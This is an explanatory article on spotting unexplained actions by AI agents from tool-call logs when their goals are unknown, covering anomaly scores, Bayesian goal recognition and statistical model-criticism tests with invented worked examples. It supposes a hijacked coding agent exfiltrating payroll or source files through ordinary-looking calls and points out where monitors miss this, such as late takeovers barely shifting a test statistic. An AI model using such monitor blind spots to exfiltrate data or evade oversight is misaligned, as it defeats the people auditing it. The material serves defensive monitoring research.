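# Out-of-distribution detection of AI agent actions without knowing the agent's goals

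## What the observer sees and what counts as a novel action

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising data that come from a different source than the data a system learned from, or that a person took as normal. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the name to 2017. Their standard case is an image classifier given a picture outside all its categories, such as a food classifier given a selfie. The idea is older in computer security, where Dorothy Denning published the founding paper on detecting intruders through anomalies in 1987. She assumed that malicious behaviour on a computer differs recognisably from normal use. Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, complain that researchers then applied her assumptions almost unaltered to networks, though she had made them for single machines.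 Their complaint is relevant to AI agents because people are now applying both traditions to them.

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as opening a file, running a command, querying a database or sending a message. Each action is a tool call. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of an agent's actions and their results in one run. The observer is the person or program that watches the actions and decides whether to raise an alarm. The observer has a log of past trajectories but no statement of the agent's goal.

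### The log and the missing goal

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a system for finding abnormal agent runs, write the agent's behaviour as

aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T)

where aₜ is the next action, hₜ the history of earlier actions and results, G the objective, T the set of tools, and π the agent's policy, meaning the rule that turns the other three into an action. The observer sees hₜ and aₜ, usually knows T, and lacks G and π. This is roughly the view from a gateway, a relay between agent and tools that records each call's input, output and place in the order. Some detectors need more than that. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one, MindGuard, that works from the attention weights inside the language model, so it is of no use to an observer who cannot open the model. The detector in that paper uses only what is visible from outside.

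An observer may lack G for several reasons. The agent may belong to someone else, as when a company runs a tool server that outside agents call. The owner may keep the prompt confidential, a case Liu and colleagues specifically designed their system to handle. Or the observer may have the written task, but something else has started to steer the agent. For example, a user may ask for something outside the agent's intended scope, such as direct access to the file system, or a tool may return text with a hidden instruction to disregard earlier commands. In Liu and colleagues' formulas for these two cases, G stays the same and only the history changes, so even an observer who knows the assigned goal could predict the wrong next call.

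Waiting for the task to fail is a poor way to detect anomalies. According to *TrajAD* (2026), which trains a language model to judge whole trajectories, anomalies do not always make the task fail immediately, and a pointless loop can be hard to tell from a complicated but necessary step.

### A running example

The following example is invented, and later sections use it in their calculations. A company lets a coding agent work on its software. The agent can make 20 types of tool call, including opening a file or folder, searching the code and running the tests. The observer's log contains 10,000 calls from 400 trajectories, but no prompts. The most common type of call, opening a file or folder, appears 2,500 times, and the rarest, deleting a branch (a parallel copy of the code), appears 3 times. In trajectory 401, the agent opens a folder of payroll records, which no logged call has touched.

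Whether that call is new depends on the level of description. The observer has to choose a level before any count is meaningful, and no choice is neutral. The call is of the most common type, but no earlier call had both that type and that target. If the observer compares the full text of every call, a large share will be new, because agents constantly write new search terms and code.

The call to open the folder is the same whether the agent is repairing a script that computes salaries, looking for passwords, obeying an instruction planted in a web page, or following a mistyped path.

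### Rare, out-of-distribution, novel, unexplained, harmful

The literature uses "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" inconsistently, as *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) notes. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains one common scheme with cats. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly because a different process produced it. A LaPerm, an unusual breed, is an outlier because it is rare but still a cat. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed. The review then drops the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. That is sensible in a review of methods but less so for an observer who has to decide what to do after an alarm, so the terms stay separate here, and "anomaly" means anything that scores as unusual under a chosen model, whatever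 the cause.

Whether an action is *rare* depends only on how often it occurs. Branch deletion is rare, at 3 calls in 10,000, but a developer who asked for a cleanup would find nothing wrong with it.

An action is *out-of-distribution* if a different process produced it than the one that produced the log. The observer cannot see the process and has to infer it. Deleting a branch is rare but not out-of-distribution, because the same agent doing the same kind of work occasionally deletes one. An action can also be common but out-of-distribution, which is more worrying. If a planted instruction makes the agent open the usual source files in order to copy them to a stranger, a different process is producing its actions, but each call to open a file is of the most common type in the log.

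*Novel* means absent from the record so far, at the chosen level of description. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that a thing can only be novel in comparison with something else, and *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) adds that the same object may be novel to one agent and familiar to another. When an agent first opens a file that a colleague created this morning, the action is novel but hardly out-of-distribution, because ordinary work on a growing code base constantly involves opening files for the first time.

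Whether an action is *unexplained* depends on the observer's hypotheses, not on the log. An action is unexplained if none of the current hypotheses makes it reasonably probable. Formally, the concern is that the hypothesis set is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true hypothesis. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) presents a theory under which a predictor can detect that its own hypothesis set is misspecified. The payroll call is novel, but "repair the salary script" would explain it well if the observer had thought of it. Now suppose that the agent had opened a holiday calendar at the start of all 400 logged runs. A model of its habits would predict that call with near certainty, but no software task on the observer's list would account for it. The call is explained as a habit but not as a means to an end, so an observer who calls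 an action unexplained needs to specify which kind of hypothesis they mean.

Whether an action is *harmful* depends on its consequences, and none of the other four terms settles that. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) uses separate functions for novelty and harm. One measures how dissimilar a situation is from past experience, and the other, called regret, measures how much worse the outcome was than the best available action would have given. Nobody can know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known, they point out, so regret can only be measured afterward. In their test on a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, an agent that planned with the wrong value for gravity or for the pole's length did just as well as before, even though the novelty was real. An action can also have an explanation and still be harmful,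 as when the explanation is theft. Plan recognition, the field that infers plans from actions, therefore distinguishes suspicious plans, which fit a known hostile pattern, from anomalous ones, which fit no known pattern.

This approach sometimes can't detect a common command used for a bad purpose, but a call that is ordinary by itself can be unusual in context. The review with the cats distinguishes contextual anomalies, which are unusual given the circumstances, from group anomalies, in which every item is normal but the series is not. Liu and colleagues describe a clinic agent that makes its tool calls in a familiar order but refers a patient with a painful foot to the ear, nose and throat department. In the running example, 40 file openings in a row followed by an upload might be a group anomaly. The observer can only detect these anomalies if the log includes the relevant context. The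 clinic's log includes the patient's complaint, which the observer can compare with the referral, but the reason for opening a payroll folder may be in a prompt that the observer never gets.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn these distinctions into an alarm, the observer needs probabilities. A behaviour model is any rule that gives the probability of the next action from the history, with or without reference to goals. The likelihood of a hypothesis or model is the probability it gives to the observed actions. The simplest behaviour model ignores the history and uses the frequency of each action in the log, so in the running example it gives 0.25 to opening a file or folder and 0.0003 to deleting a branch.

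A score measures how unusual an action is, commonly as the negative logarithm of its probability, which is about 1.4 for the first call and 8.1 for the second. The observer raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, so a branch deletion triggers an alarm if the threshold is 8 but not if it is 9. When actions are counted by type and target, the payroll folder has a frequency of zero and therefore an infinite score. Everything else that has never happened gets the same score, including the harmless file from this morning, so raw frequencies cannot rank unseen actions.

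A false alarm is an alarm on an action that is not of the kind sought, and a miss is an action of that kind that raises no alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of the next 1,000 calls are of the kind sought, and that the detector raises 30 alarms, 8 of them correct. That makes 22 false alarms and 2 misses. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 of 30, or 27%. Recall is the share of sought actions that the detector catches, here 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.40. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary calls that raise an alarm: 22 of 990, or 2.2%. (Some papers count normal items as the positive class, as Yang and colleagues do in describing how researchers evaluate anomaly detection, and then the words switch sides.)

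All of these change when the threshold moves. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate over every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly picked sought action scores higher than a randomly picked ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank actions, so the threshold must be chosen separately.

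### Whose distribution?

Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection for agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and reward. It studies situations that are new to the agent rather than actions that are new to an observer. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) finds no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" in that field and proposes two types: the agent reaches a state that it hardly met in training, or the environment responds to its actions differently than it did in training. In both, the reference distribution is the agent's own training experience, whereas for the observer of a coding agent it is the log.

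In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) added random noise to simple simulated control tasks and, partway through a run, made the noise correlated over time without making it stronger. Their detector, DEXTER, computes statistical features over the last ten steps and measures how easily random splits of the data isolate them. The leading earlier method, PEDM, compares each step with a prediction. On a test that consisted of the noise alone, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.83, depending on the pattern, while PEDM was at chance. PEDM often did better on severe, abrupt faults. For example, when the experimenters added strong noise to the actions in the cart-and-pole task, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER scored 0.55.

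*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated lunar lander, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered physics. A version of PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, though no detector led on every fault. The best AUROC was 0.999 for sensor noise but 0.636 for physics that changed only when the main engine fired. PEDM was also the slowest to raise an alarm, on average 272 steps after the fault out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score it had produced on held-out fault-free data. A high AUROC therefore did not guarantee a timely alarm, and there is no obvious reason why this would be specific to the lunar lander.

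The AUROC figures themselves do not carry over. Mittag and colleagues used one fixed policy for every run, clean or faulty, so the lander's goal was always to land. The faults changed its sensors, controls or physics. In the payroll case, the files, tools and permissions may be the same as last week, and opening a folder of spreadsheets may be familiar to the agent even though the call is new to the observer. An agent can also encounter a new situation and respond with a call that is common in the log.

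A scheme closer to the observer's position comes from a programme on coping with novelty run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It sorts novelties into eight levels, and Chadwick and colleagues apply it to a simulated fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. Level 3 covers new actions by outside agents, such as a launcher becoming mobile. Level 7 covers their new goals, such as a launcher switching from defending the store to destroying the jet. The pilot can see that a launcher has become mobile, but a launcher with a new mission may keep firing the same missiles from the same place. The pilot can then detect the change only by working out which mission makes the pattern of launches more probable.

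## Inferring goals from a fixed list, and what happens when the true goal is missing

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. Working out which mission makes a pattern of launches more probable is one example. The usual approach is Bayesian. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, derives action probabilities from each goal, and updates the probabilities of the goals after each action. This can work well when the true goal is on the list, but an observer who does not know the agent's goals can't be sure that it is.

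### From a goal to action probabilities

A goal hypothesis is a candidate statement of what the agent is trying to achieve, such as "fix the failing tests". It gives no action a probability until the observer adds an assumption about how agents pursue goals. Perfect rationality would be too strict, because a single wasted step would rule out the true goal. Researchers therefore often assume a noisily rational agent, which mostly takes actions that lead cheaply to its goal but sometimes takes worse ones. The common formula is the Boltzmann model, borrowed from physics:

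P(action | goal, β) = exp(−β × cost of the action) ÷ Σ exp(−β × cost)

The cost of an action is the lowest total cost of any route to the goal that starts with it, and the sum runs over every action the agent could have taken. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost routes. Suppose cost is the number of steps, and three available calls lead to the goal in 3, 4 and 6 steps. If β is 0, the agent acts at random, so each call has a probability of one third. If β is 1, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. If β is 3, the shortest route gets 95% and the longest about 0.01%.

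Bayes' rule then turns action probabilities into goal probabilities:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ Σ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the action. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next action. The sum runs over the listed goals only, so the posteriors add up to 1 whatever the agent does.

### The payroll call under three goals

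In the running example, suppose that the observer lists three goals for the coding agent and considers them equally probable: fix the failing tests, upgrade a library, and rewrite the documentation. The agent opens the payroll folder. Let the probability of that call be 0.001 if the agent is fixing tests and 0.0001 under each of the other two goals. The posterior of "fix the failing tests" is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) = 83%

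The other two goals have about 8% each. The observer is now fairly confident that the agent is fixing tests, although the call was improbable under all three goals. If the call's probabilities under the three goals had been 0.9, 0.09 and 0.09, the posterior would have been the same, because the likelihoods affect the posterior only through their ratios. The posterior therefore shows how probable each goal is relative to the others, but not whether any of them is right.

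More evidence can make this worse. If the agent makes a second call with the same three probabilities, the inferred probability that its goal is "fix the failing tests" rises to 98%, while the probability that an agent with that goal would make both calls falls to one in a million.

The observer also cannot tell from the raw likelihood alone whether the true goal is missing from the list. If the observer describes calls in fine detail, nearly every call is improbable, even under the true goal. The observer needs to know how improbable an agent's calls usually are, which significance tests of a behaviour model measure.

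*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same mistake in a robot. A woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot can represent the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table. It makes this mistake because its calculation only compares the hypotheses it has and leaves out the possibility that none of them is correct.

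### A list that contains the answer by definition

The standard definition of goal recognition assumes that the true goal is on the list. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines the set of possible goals to include the correct hidden goal and requires a solution to be a nonempty subset of that set, so "none of these" is not an allowed answer. In the paper's example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. A recognizer would probably label an agent spelling BAD as spelling SAD, since both words require putting the A on the D. The paper allows for noisy observations, which belong to no plan for the goal, such as a false reading from a failed sensor. An action that fits no listed goal can therefore count as an error in the data, but not as a sign that the list is missing a goal.

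*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that its definition assumes the true goal is on the list. It also describes a widely used alternative to the Boltzmann formula, due to Ramírez and Geffner. For each goal, the observer finds the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and subtracts the cost of the lowest-cost plan with or without them. The method picks the goal with the smallest difference, however large that difference is. In one of the paper's examples, a plan that fits the observations takes 7 steps for one goal and 9 for the other, though 3 steps would be enough for either. The differences are 4 and 6, so the method picks the first goal. That is the true goal in the example, but an agent that takes more than twice as many steps as it needs might also be pursuing a goal that isn't on the list.

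In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) drop the assumption of rationality but still infer the goal from a fixed list. They train a separate policy for each candidate goal by imitating demonstrations, then choose the goal whose policy comes closest to the observed actions. They name the closed, known set of goals as a limitation, and say that recognising goals outside it would take further tools, such as novelty detection or goal discovery. Their experiments used at most six candidate goals. As is normal in this field, the true goal was always among them, so the scores don't show how a method behaves when the true goal is missing.

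### Inferring β together with the goal

One remedy keeps the list but stops treating β as a constant. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, put a joint probability on each pair of a goal and a value of β, and update both with every observation:

P(goal, β | action) ∝ P(action | goal, β) × P(goal, β)

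If the true goal is on the list, the actions look efficient under some goal, and the probability moves to that goal with a high β. If the true goal is missing, the actions look wasteful under every listed goal. The best explanation left is that the agent is acting almost at random, so the probability moves to low values of β and spreads out over the goals. Bobu and colleagues call β the "situational confidence" and raise a flag when its most probable value falls below a threshold for every goal on the list.

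Suppose, as an invented example, that the coding agent has 20 possible calls at each step. Under each of three goals, one call leads straight toward the goal and each of the other 19 adds three steps. The observer starts by treating β = 0, 1 and 3 as equally probable. A given detour then has a probability of 0.05 if β is 0, about 0.026 if β is 1, and about 0.0001 if β is 3. After one call that is a detour under all three goals, the posterior probability of β = 0 is 66%. After five such calls it is 97%, while each goal's probability is still one third. If the five calls had instead led straight toward one of the goals, the combination of that goal and β = 3 would have had a posterior probability of about 96%. The method can therefore distinguish uncertainty about which goal is right from a case where no listed goal fits, but a single call is weak evidence.

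The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the costs, because doubling all the costs and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the scale of the cost function, and they suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated trajectories whose goals are known.

### The robot-arm experiments

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm with seven joints. The robot observed humans, so the experiments are evidence about people's behaviour and not directly about AI agents.

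They asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand while it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses were 19 ways of weighting three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. β could take nine values between 0.01 and 100. Summing over every possible path of an arm is impossible, so they approximated the denominator of the Boltzmann formula with 1,500 sampled trajectories.

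When participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred a high β for the correct hypothesis from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread almost evenly over all the hypotheses at the lowest values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations made this clearer.

Two other cases went less well. With a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes from the coffee also avoided the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and β was low again when the robot used all 12 demonstrations together. In the second case, the goal of keeping the cup close to the table was on the list. According to the robot's formula, the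 best way to do this was to lower the cup immediately and keep it just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the goal clearly.

Bobu and colleagues then studied physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. Joint inference was too slow for this, so they estimated β from the effort of the push. They computed the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features in the robot's model. If the actual push was much stronger, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the estimate of β came out low. In recordings of single pushes by 12 more people, the estimate was significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). This difference in averages does not give a rate of false alarms or misses.

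In a final user study, 12 participants corrected the arm during four tasks. In two tasks the correction concerned a feature in the robot's model, and in the other two the feature was missing from the model. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, without being told how they worked. One always learned from the push, and the other learned less when its estimate of β was low. The study measured regret, defined here as the gap in features between the robot's motion and the desired motion. The version that estimated β had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the model included it. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the version that estimated β, though they did not rate it as better at completing the task.

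The benefit in the user study came from ignoring pushes that the robot could not explain. This makes sense for a robot learning what its user wants, but someone monitoring a coding agent would want to look closely at the actions that no goal on the list explains. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low, which is closer to an alarm, but they did not test this in the study.

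### What β cannot distinguish

Bobu and colleagues think their biggest limit may be that a robot can explain an action fairly well even when the true goal is missing, and so mistake the missing goal for slight noise. This happens more often with a richer list, because some hypothesis will nearly always come close. It happened with a list of only three features when people avoided the laptop by accident, so an observer who lists hundreds of software tasks should expect many more such mistakes. A coding agent that copies source files to a stranger could keep a high β, because "fix the failing tests" predicts most of its calls. Bobu and colleagues think the solution is more data and more variety in it, since one wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain everything an agent does. That is reasonable for a household robot, but an observer may have to decide about the payroll folder before it has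 12 more trajectories.

The other limit is that the observer can't use β to distinguish a missing goal from a wrong noise model. A low β shows that the observed actions are inefficient according to the observer's cost function. The agent may be pursuing an unlisted goal, or it may be pursuing a listed one in a way the Boltzmann model doesn't describe, like the people who lowered the cup gradually.

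In a cleaner case of this, Elhadad and colleagues made a simulated agent in a grid world turn one way and back before each action, without changing its path. The Boltzmann model treats each turn as a wasted step, so β would be low for every goal, even though the true goal was on the list and the habit was perfectly regular. With six goals and 30% of the trajectory visible, their policies learned by imitation reached F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.84, compared with 0.57 for a method that learned its policies by reward. So an observer can learn an agent's habits and stop mistaking them for noise. But this requires demonstrations sorted by goal, and the log in the running example has no prompts to sort by. Language-model agents presumably have plenty of habits, such as reopening a file they have just read, and an observer without labelled runs would have trouble telling these from a hidden purpose.

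Whether an alarm sounds also depends on the level of description from the running example, because it sets how many possible calls the observer counts. An agent with β = 0 chooses evenly among all of them. If the observer counts only the 20 types of call, random choice gives each a probability of 0.05, which is 50 times the 0.001 that the payroll call has under "fix the failing tests". The call is then evidence for a low β. If the observer counts types and targets together and there are 10,000 possible calls, random choice gives the payroll call a probability of 0.0001. This is a tenth of its probability under "fix the failing tests", so the same call now counts as purposeful.

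### Proposing new goals as actions come in

Another remedy is to let the list grow. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, wanted to explain how people guess goals so quickly when so many are possible. In their test game, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and an observer guesses the word. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words were possible.

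Their algorithm tracks only a few goals at a time. After each action, it proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics of which letters tend to follow each other. It then plans a route to each proposed word and uses the Boltzmann model to check how well that route explains all the actions so far. Each proposal gets a weight that combines its prior with this fit and corrects for how often the algorithm proposes that word. The algorithm then resamples the goals according to their weights, which removes the poor ones. For example, if someone stacks an I on "nk", the algorithm may propose "pink". If the person then puts a T on the P, the algorithm drops "pink", because the T would have to come off again before the P could be used.

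Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's guesses with those of 100 people on 16 scenarios, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The algorithm scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many goals it kept. Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them against the actions scored between 0.30 and 0.32. When the participants were split in half, the two halves' guesses overlapped by 0.44. The differences between methods are modest, and the scores measure resemblance to human guessing, not the ability to notice that no guess fits. The version that best matched the participants kept only two goals at a time, which suggests that an observer can manage without a long list.

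Every goal was still a dictionary word, however, so the algorithm replaces a short fixed list with a long implicit one. If the person had been building a pattern of colours or spelling a name, it would have kept proposing and ranking words.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models could be a more flexible source of goals because they can describe nearly any purpose in words, but the systematic evidence so far is about how well they choose from a list. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, with no worked examples or extra training ("zero-shot"). The models had to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and then name the goal or goals with the highest score. The problems came from four simulated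 domains, including block stacking and deliveries by truck, and had about 14 candidate goals on average.

An answer was correct if it named the true goal, even alongside others. Precision here is the average share of named goals that were correct. For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues ran a conventional landmark method, which scores each goal by the share of its unavoidable steps that the agent has already taken.

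| Recogniser | Correct, 10% of actions seen | Correct, 50% seen | Correct, all seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

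GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with public weights, did better than GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model. It beat the landmark method at 10% partly because it named more goals, 4.9 on average against 1.3, which also lowered its precision. GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence. Gusmão and colleagues think it relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and failed to combine the evidence from the actions. Having to give scores before reasons may also have affected the models' results, and newer models may do much better.

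The reasons GPT-4o gave were often unreliable. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did, and it sometimes picked a single goal when others fitted equally well. Whether or not there was an alarm, an observer should not assume that such an explanation reflects how the model arrived at its score.

Since the scores had to add up to 1 across the listed goals, the models could not use them to report that no goal fitted. Even so, Qwen sometimes declared a sequence of actions impossible and refused to choose, and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score because the actions seemed to break the rules of the domain. The true goal was on the list in both cases, but the sequences looked impossible because some actions were missing from the record and the prompt had not mentioned possible gaps. An observer with an incomplete log would raise false alarms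 for the same reason.

### Whether a goal generator leaves anything unexplained

Suppose the observer drops the list and uses a language model to generate goals for the coding agent. After the payroll call, the model could generate "open the payroll folder". The call has a probability of nearly 1 under that goal. The model can generate a goal like this for any action, so an observer who looks only at likelihoods will never find an action unexplained.

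The prior prevents this. Few agents have the sole purpose of opening a payroll folder, so suppose that goal has a prior of one in a million. Its prior times its likelihood is then about 0.000001. For "fix the failing tests" the product is ⅓ × 0.001, or about 0.0003, which is more than 300 times that of the made-to-measure goal. Now suppose the agent opens two more folders, one with bank details and one with home addresses, each with a probability of 0.001 if it is fixing tests. The goal "collect staff records" predicts all three calls, while "open the payroll folder" predicts only the first. If "collect staff records" also has a prior of one in a million and gives each call a probability of 0.1, its product is three times that of "fix the failing tests", which makes it the better explanation. It needs only one improbable assumption to account for three calls, whereas a generator that invents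 a new goal for every call adds an assumption each time, and each one lowers the product.

A goal generator can leave actions unexplained, provided that the observer weights each proposed goal by its prior probability. An action is then unexplained to the extent that every goal that predicts it has a very low prior, and the observer still has to decide how low is too low. Testing a proposed goal against later actions also helps, since the generator could not have fitted the goal to those.

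The priors are hard to obtain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues started from the frequencies of English words, and still had to flatten them considerably to match what people expect in a word game. No comparable list of frequencies exists for the goals of AI agents. An observer could count past tasks whose prompts are known, but a goal that has never occurred would get a prior of zero, which no action could then raise. Reserving some probability for "something else" avoids the zero but doesn't identify the goal. A language model could rate the plausibility of any goal, but the overconfidence that Gusmão and colleagues found is a reason to check such ratings before relying on them. If the model rates its own proposed goals as too plausible, every trajectory will have a plausible explanation and the observer will never raise an alarm.

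## Testing whether any known behaviour model fits

Instead of comparing goals, an observer can also take one behaviour model at a time and ask whether it could have produced the observed actions. Statisticians call this model criticism, as opposed to model selection, which picks the best of several candidates. Model criticism doesn't require a rival explanation. If a die lands on six 40 times in 100 rolls, a gambler can conclude that it isn't fair without knowing how someone loaded it.

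The payroll example showed why posterior probabilities can't test whether any known behaviour model fits. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how programs predict each other's behaviour, warn that a model can have all the posterior probability even if it only gives every observed action a probability above zero. Unlike β, the "situational confidence" from the robot-arm experiments, model criticism isn't tied to one formula for noise. It works with any behaviour model, including one the observer fitted to the log without considering goals.

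### The p-value of an action

The usual tool is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model is correct. For a single call, "at least as extreme" can mean "no more probable", so the p-value is the total probability of all calls that are no more probable than the observed one. Under the model whose probabilities are the frequencies in the log, the rarest type of call, deleting a branch, has a p-value of 0.0003, and the most common, opening a file or folder, has a p-value of 1.

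This solves the problem that nearly every call is improbable when described in fine detail. If a model gives 10,000 different calls a probability of 0.0001 each, every call has a p-value of 1, because none is less probable than the rest. The payroll call had a probability of 0.001 under "fix the failing tests". If calls with that probability or lower make up half of what an agent does while fixing tests, the p-value is 0.5 and the call is not unusual. If they make up 0.2%, the p-value is 0.002.

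The same reasoning extends to sequences. In an example from *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015), an observer has a hypothesis about an agent that chooses among three actions. The hypothesis assigns each action a probability, which changes at every step because it depends on the history.

| Step | Predicted for action 1 | Predicted for action 2 | Predicted for action 3 | Observed action | Its predicted probability |
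|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) points out that the observer cannot rule out this hypothesis, because it gave a nonzero probability to every action that occurred. Only action 1 at step 4 would have refuted it. Still, the agent took the most probable action under the hypothesis in only one of the five steps.

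The example is small enough to work out exactly. The five observed actions have a joint probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.00048. The hypothesis allows 162 sequences, and 15 of them, including the observed one, are at least this improbable. Their probabilities add up to a p-value of 0.0057. An observer who rejects hypotheses at p-values below 1% would reject this one after five actions, without any other idea of what the agent is doing.

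A real agent has too many possible sequences to list, so the observer has to sample them. With 20 types of call, there are more than 10³² sequences of 25 calls, the average trajectory length in the running example.

### Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test

Classical model criticism usually assumes that the data points are independent and all come from the same distribution. An agent's actions depend on what happened earlier, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use simulation. After each observed action, their algorithm goes through five steps:

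1. Draw an action from the model's probabilities for that moment, given the real history, and add it to a reference sequence.
2. Draw N more actions in the same way and add one to each of N comparison sequences.
3. Score every sequence by how well it matches the model's predictions, and subtract the score of the reference sequence. The result is the test statistic, T.
4. Fit a curve to the N values of T from the comparison sequences. The model generated these sequences itself, so the curve shows how T varies when the model is correct.
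5. Compute T for the agent's real actions and see how unusual it is on that curve.

The test uses three scores. The ratio score divides the model's probability for each observed action by its probability for the most likely action at that step, then averages the results. In the table it is 0.47, whereas a correct model would score 0.81 on average. The distance score measures how far the probability of the observed action is from the probabilities of the actions the model tends to choose. The frequency score ignores the order of the actions and compares how often each one occurred with how often the model predicted it overall. In the table, the three actions occurred 20%, 40% and 40% of the time, and the average predictions were 32%, 22% and 46%. The overlap is 0.82 out of 1, which is unremarkable for five actions, so the frequency score does not reveal the mismatch that the ratio score does.

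Ideally, the true model would get the highest average score and no other model would match it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy do not know whether such a score exists in general, so they combine imperfect ones by averaging the differences. For a single score z, the statistic after t actions is

T = (1/t) × Σ [z(actions up to step τ) − z(reference actions up to step τ)]

where τ runs from 1 to t. This has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. The first action is part of all t terms and the last action is part of only one, so early actions count for much more. With the ratio score and a trajectory of 25 calls, the first call has about 95 times the weight of the last. If a planted instruction takes over the coding agent near the end of a run, the statistic will hardly move. An observer who worries about this should score a window of recent calls instead.

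The curve in step 4 is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side:

f(x) = (2/ω) × φ(u) × Φ(s × u), with u = (x − ξ)/ω

φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The parameter ξ sets the location, ω the width and s the skew. If s is 0, the distribution is an ordinary normal distribution. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that T becomes normally distributed in the long run but can be heavily skewed early on. In one of their examples, a skew-normal curve fitted the distribution of T closely after 10 steps, while an ordinary normal curve did not.

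They then approximate the p-value by the height of the curve at the observed T divided by its height at the peak. This ratio is easier to compute than the area in the tails, but the two are not equal. On a normal curve, the height falls to 1% of the peak about three standard deviations from the centre, where the true probability of a result at least that extreme is about 0.24%. A nominal 1% test of this kind therefore produces fewer false alarms and more misses than a true 1% test.

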